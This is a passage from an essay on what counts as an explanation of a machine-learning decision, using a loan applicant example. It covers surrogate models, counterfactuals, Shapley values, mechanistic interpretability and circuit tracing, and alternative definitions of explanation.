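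A lender also differs from a physicist in that it chooses the features and the neighbourhood, and may benefit from an explanation that makes its decision look fair. Suppose its model refuses people because of their postcode, and incomes are lower in the postcodes it refuses. A surrogate based only on income might predict the scores of real applicants quite well. But it would give a refused applicant a false reason, because her score would not change if she raised her income without moving house. The lender could detect this by changing income while holding the postcode fixed. A surrogate therefore has to predict the effects of changing one feature at a time, not just the scores of typical applicants.

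### A kit for making explanations

Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) take a position between these two in *Explaining Explanations in AI*. They also compare surrogates with scientific models, but distinguish such models from the explanations people give each other. They describe a surrogate as a "do it yourself kit" for explanations.

Our applicant could use her surrogate in this way to predict the effect of a higher x1, or to work out how far x1 would have to rise for approval. She has to derive either explanation from the surrogate herself, and she has to know which question to ask.

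She also has to know which answers to trust. Mittelstadt and colleagues use a classification by the philosopher Mary Hesse, who divided a model's properties into those known to match the thing modelled, those known not to match and those nobody has checked. For the applicant's surrogate, the effect of a small change in x1 matches, but the score of −1.29 for someone at (−0.8, −0.5) does not. If the lender has tested the surrogate only near her record, it does not know how well most of the surrogate's other properties match. Mittelstadt and colleagues think surrogates can be extremely useful to experts who know these limits, but find it highly questionable whether they are useful to people affected by decisions.

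They use an example from Miller to show how a linear surrogate can fail. You believe that a creature with six legs and four wings is a bee. If you learn that it has three wings, you will probably conclude it has lost one. If you learn that it has two, you may decide it is a fly. You would call it a spider only if it had eight legs and no wings. A linear model gives each wing the same effect whatever the number of legs, so it cannot represent this reasoning.

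Some of the toolkit's limits come from choices its user may never see. To measure how much part of an image matters, a method has to replace that part with something. If the replacement is grey, grey areas of the image will appear to have no effect. If the method blurs the part instead, colour will appear not to matter, because blurring removes fine texture but keeps colour.

The idea of a kit fits the house-price experiment well, since people there used surrogates to work out their next change. But a lender could provide a kit with no fidelity error by letting the applicant enter altered records on a web page and see f's own scores. With 50 features, though, she might need dozens of queries to discover which ones matter, while a sparse surrogate would show her at once. A surrogate therefore helps people decide which questions to ask, as well as answer them.

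Mittelstadt and colleagues would still prefer to give most people contrastive explanations directly. A counterfactual comes from f itself, so it involves no approximation, but it may not be relevant to what the person wants to know. Mittelstadt and colleagues also want people to be able to ask follow-up questions and challenge the decision. To allow this, a lender might need to provide both a counterfactual and a surrogate with its limits stated.

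### Matching a network's internal steps

Researchers can also answer the objection about reasons by requiring an explanation to match what happens inside the model. Mechanistic interpretability, which studies the internal computations of neural networks, aims for such explanations. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful to the extent that its intermediate results also match the model's at each layer.

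They do not specify how to measure the match, but squared differences would give

Σᵢ E[‖sᵢ(x) − aᵢ(x)‖²]

where aᵢ(x) is the model's activity at layer i for input x, sᵢ(x) is what the explanation predicts for that layer, and the average is over a chosen distribution of inputs. The term for the output layer is the fidelity error. In the example with squares, the explanation "multiply x1 by x2" makes that term zero but predicts nothing to compare with 1.69 and 0.09. The explanation "square the sum and the difference, subtract, and divide by four" matches every step.

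In 2025, researchers at Anthropic published a method of this kind for language models, called circuit tracing. One neuron in a language model often responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers trained a replacement for the neurons with many more units, only a few of which are active at a time. Many of these units respond to something people can name. (The researchers call these units "features", but they are internal to the model, unlike the features of a credit application.) Training minimises the squared difference between the outputs of the original neurons and those of the replacement, summed over the layers, plus a penalty for active units. This has the same form as F + Ω in the surrogate definition, except that the comparison takes place inside the network.

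The replacement model makes substantial errors. In a test with an 18-layer model, its most likely next word matched the original's for only about half of a varied set of prompts. To explain the response to one prompt, the researchers add a correction at each layer equal to the replacement's error there. They also copy the original model's attention patterns, which determine how information moves between words. The corrected replacement then gives exactly the same output as the original for that prompt.

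This exact match is no evidence that the explanation is right, because the corrections guarantee the match, just as the constant surrogate is guaranteed a point error of zero. The corrections may also contain part of the computation that the researchers want to explain. Copying the attention patterns also does not explain why the model attended to those words.

The original objection also applies to individual layers. A layer could compute a product directly or by way of squares, and a replacement trained to match the layer's output might use the wrong method. The researchers therefore test their explanations by changing the activity of particular units in the original model and checking whether its later activity and output change as the explanation predicts.

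Ayonrinde and Jaburi describe similar tests, adapted from work by Harding, for whether a pattern of activity represents something. Suppose an engineer thinks that a pattern in the lender's network represents debt. If she is right, she should be able to read an applicant's debt from it, and removing that information should make the network's predictions worse. If she copies the pattern from a heavily indebted applicant into the calculation for an applicant without debts, the network should treat that applicant as indebted.

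An explanation that predicts the activity at every layer, and the effects of such changes, would probably describe how the network works. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that its success would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence. But they admit that current statistical tests may be much too weak to support this conclusion. They also note that some published explanations noticeably change a model's performance when they replace part of its computation.

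### Is the definition too narrow?

The objection that the definition leaves out too much has two premises:

1. People accept counterfactuals, attributions and some sentences as explanations of a model's output.
2. Many of these are not functions that approximate f, so they are not surrogates from G.

It follows that the surrogate definition describes only one kind of explanation. The earlier sections support both premises, most clearly for counterfactuals.

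A defender can reply that the definition stipulates "explanation" to mean an interpretable surrogate within a paper, just as a lender may stipulate that "income" on its forms means salary. A stipulation can be useful or inconvenient, but it can't be false. The paper that introduced MAPLE also limited its definition to local explanations.

This reply succeeds, but it limits what anyone can conclude from the definition. A lender that defines income as salary cannot infer that an applicant with no salary has no money. Similarly, nobody can infer from a counterfactual's absence from G that it fails to explain a refusal. A low fidelity error also does not mean that the lender has given the explanation a court or an applicant expects, since neither has agreed to use the word this way. The stipulation does not answer the objection about reasons either, because people who receive an "explanation"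 will probably assume it contains the lender's reasons, whatever the researchers meant.

### What a wider definition admits

Herman defines an explanation as "a simple model, visualization, or text description" that uses interpretable features and approximates a more complex model. This definition covers partial dependence plots and surrogates written out in words. It still requires approximation, so it excludes a single counterfactual. It is also hard to apply to a sentence such as "your x1 was too low", which does not determine an output. Herman avoids this difficulty by focusing on models, algorithms and rules. Her definition allows more formats than the surrogate definition, but we can test whether an explanation meets it only if we can work out a prediction from the explanation.

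In *What is Interpretability?*, Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) count far more things as explanations. They apply four established accounts of scientific explanation to neural networks. On one of these accounts, we explain an event by deducing it from a law and the relevant facts. If the network's formula can serve as the law, then the formula and the applicant's record together explain her score, however long the calculation is. They argue that a complex explanation is harder to understand but is still an explanation. They define "interpretation" as turning an explanation into one that is easier to understand. On this view, a surrogate is an approximate interpretation.

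Such an explanation is easy to test by repeating the calculation. But the lender could then satisfy the definition by sending the applicant thousands of pages of arithmetic. The Court of Justice of the European Union has held that merely communicating an algorithm is not enough. Erasmus and colleagues would say that the applicant has an explanation but needs an interpretation. That doesn't solve the original problem, because we would still have to decide what makes an interpretation good.

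Ayonrinde and Jaburi's account is stricter. A valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability has to meet four conditions:

- It explains the network itself, not a larger system that uses it.
- It refers to things that really exist in the network, not to convenient fictions.
- It traces the causes of the output step by step, without gaps.
- It is falsifiable, so evidence could show it to be wrong.

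The second condition conflicts with the defence of surrogates as idealised models, because an idealisation is a convenient fiction. Together, the two conditions exclude LIME's surrogates, which do not trace the steps inside the network. Ayonrinde and Jaburi intend the account only for their own field and do not claim that other kinds of explanation are worthless.

Researchers can test an explanation of this kind only if they have access to the network's internals. They also have to choose how precise it should be, much as LIME's users choose a neighbourhood. The approach depends on people being able to understand the concepts the network uses, which Ayonrinde and Jaburi present as an unproven conjecture. The approval threshold of 0.5 is not part of the network, so our applicant could learn from even a perfect explanation of the network how the model arrived at 0.4, but not why 0.4 led to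 a refusal.

### Narrowing down the model

A definition could instead count anything as an explanation if it narrows the set of functions f might be. This is looser than Günther and colleagues' definition of an informative explanation, which also requires the remaining functions to be less able to fit random labels.

Suppose the applicant thinks that the lender uses one of six formulas, all of which give her a score of 0.4:

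- x1·x2
- 0.8·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 0.4
- 0.4·x1 + 0.25·x2
- 0.8·x1
- 0.5·x2
- 0.4 for everyone

The table shows which formulas remain possible after each thing the lender might tell her.

| What the lender tells her | Formulas that remain |
|---|---|
| Her score is 0.4 | All six |
| Raising x1 to 0.625 would lead to approval | x1·x2; 0.8·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 0.4; 0.8·x1 |
| The local surrogate, with an error of at most 0.01 if neither feature changes by more than 0.1 | x1·x2; 0.8·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 0.4 |
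| Her Shapley values are 0.2 and 0.2 | x1·x2; 0.4·x1 + 0.25·x2 |
| Both partial dependence curves are flat | x1·x2; 0.4 for everyone |
| Raising either feature helps if the other is positive and hurts if it is negative | x1·x2 |

Every kind of explanation in this report can qualify, and explanations can complement each other. The surrogate and the Shapley values are each consistent with two formulas, but only x1·x2 is consistent with both explanations. A different list of formulas would change the order, so the table does not show that sentences are generally more informative than surrogates.

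The definition must require explanatory statements to be true, because false statements also rule out formulas. If the lender wrongly gave Shapley values of 0.4 and 0.4, the applicant would be left with the formula 0.8·x1 + 0.5·x2 − 0.4. The lender can test most of these statements by querying f.

Even with that condition, the definition is too broad. Suppose the lender tells the applicant only that a stranger with features of −0.9 and 0.3 scored −0.27. This is true, and it rules out every candidate formula except x1·x2. Yet nobody would accept a stranger's score as an explanation of her refusal, and she could not use it without a short list of formulas to check it against.

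The definition is missing a condition about the reader. Sokol and Flach define explainability as reasoning that leads a chosen audience to understand a model. This reasoning applies background knowledge to insights into the model, in a particular context. They therefore want researchers to evaluate explanations by how well that audience understands the model. Asking people whether they understand is a poor test, since self-explanations from GPT-4 raised people's confidence much more than their accuracy. It is better to have them answer the questions they care about, such as which change would lead to approval, and compare their answers with f.

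A workable wider definition would combine these requirements. An explanation would have to make a claim about f that evidence could contradict, that is true within stated limits, and that helps a particular reader answer her question. The counterfactual meets these conditions, and so does the local surrogate if the lender states its neighbourhood and error. "Your x1 was too low" does not meet them until the lender says what would have been high enough.

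A drawback of this definition is that it provides no common scale for comparing explanations. Researchers can compare the fidelity error of LIME and MAPLE on the same model and neighbourhood without knowing what a reader wants to learn. To compare a surrogate with a counterfactual, they would first have to choose a reader and a question, and a different choice could reverse the result.
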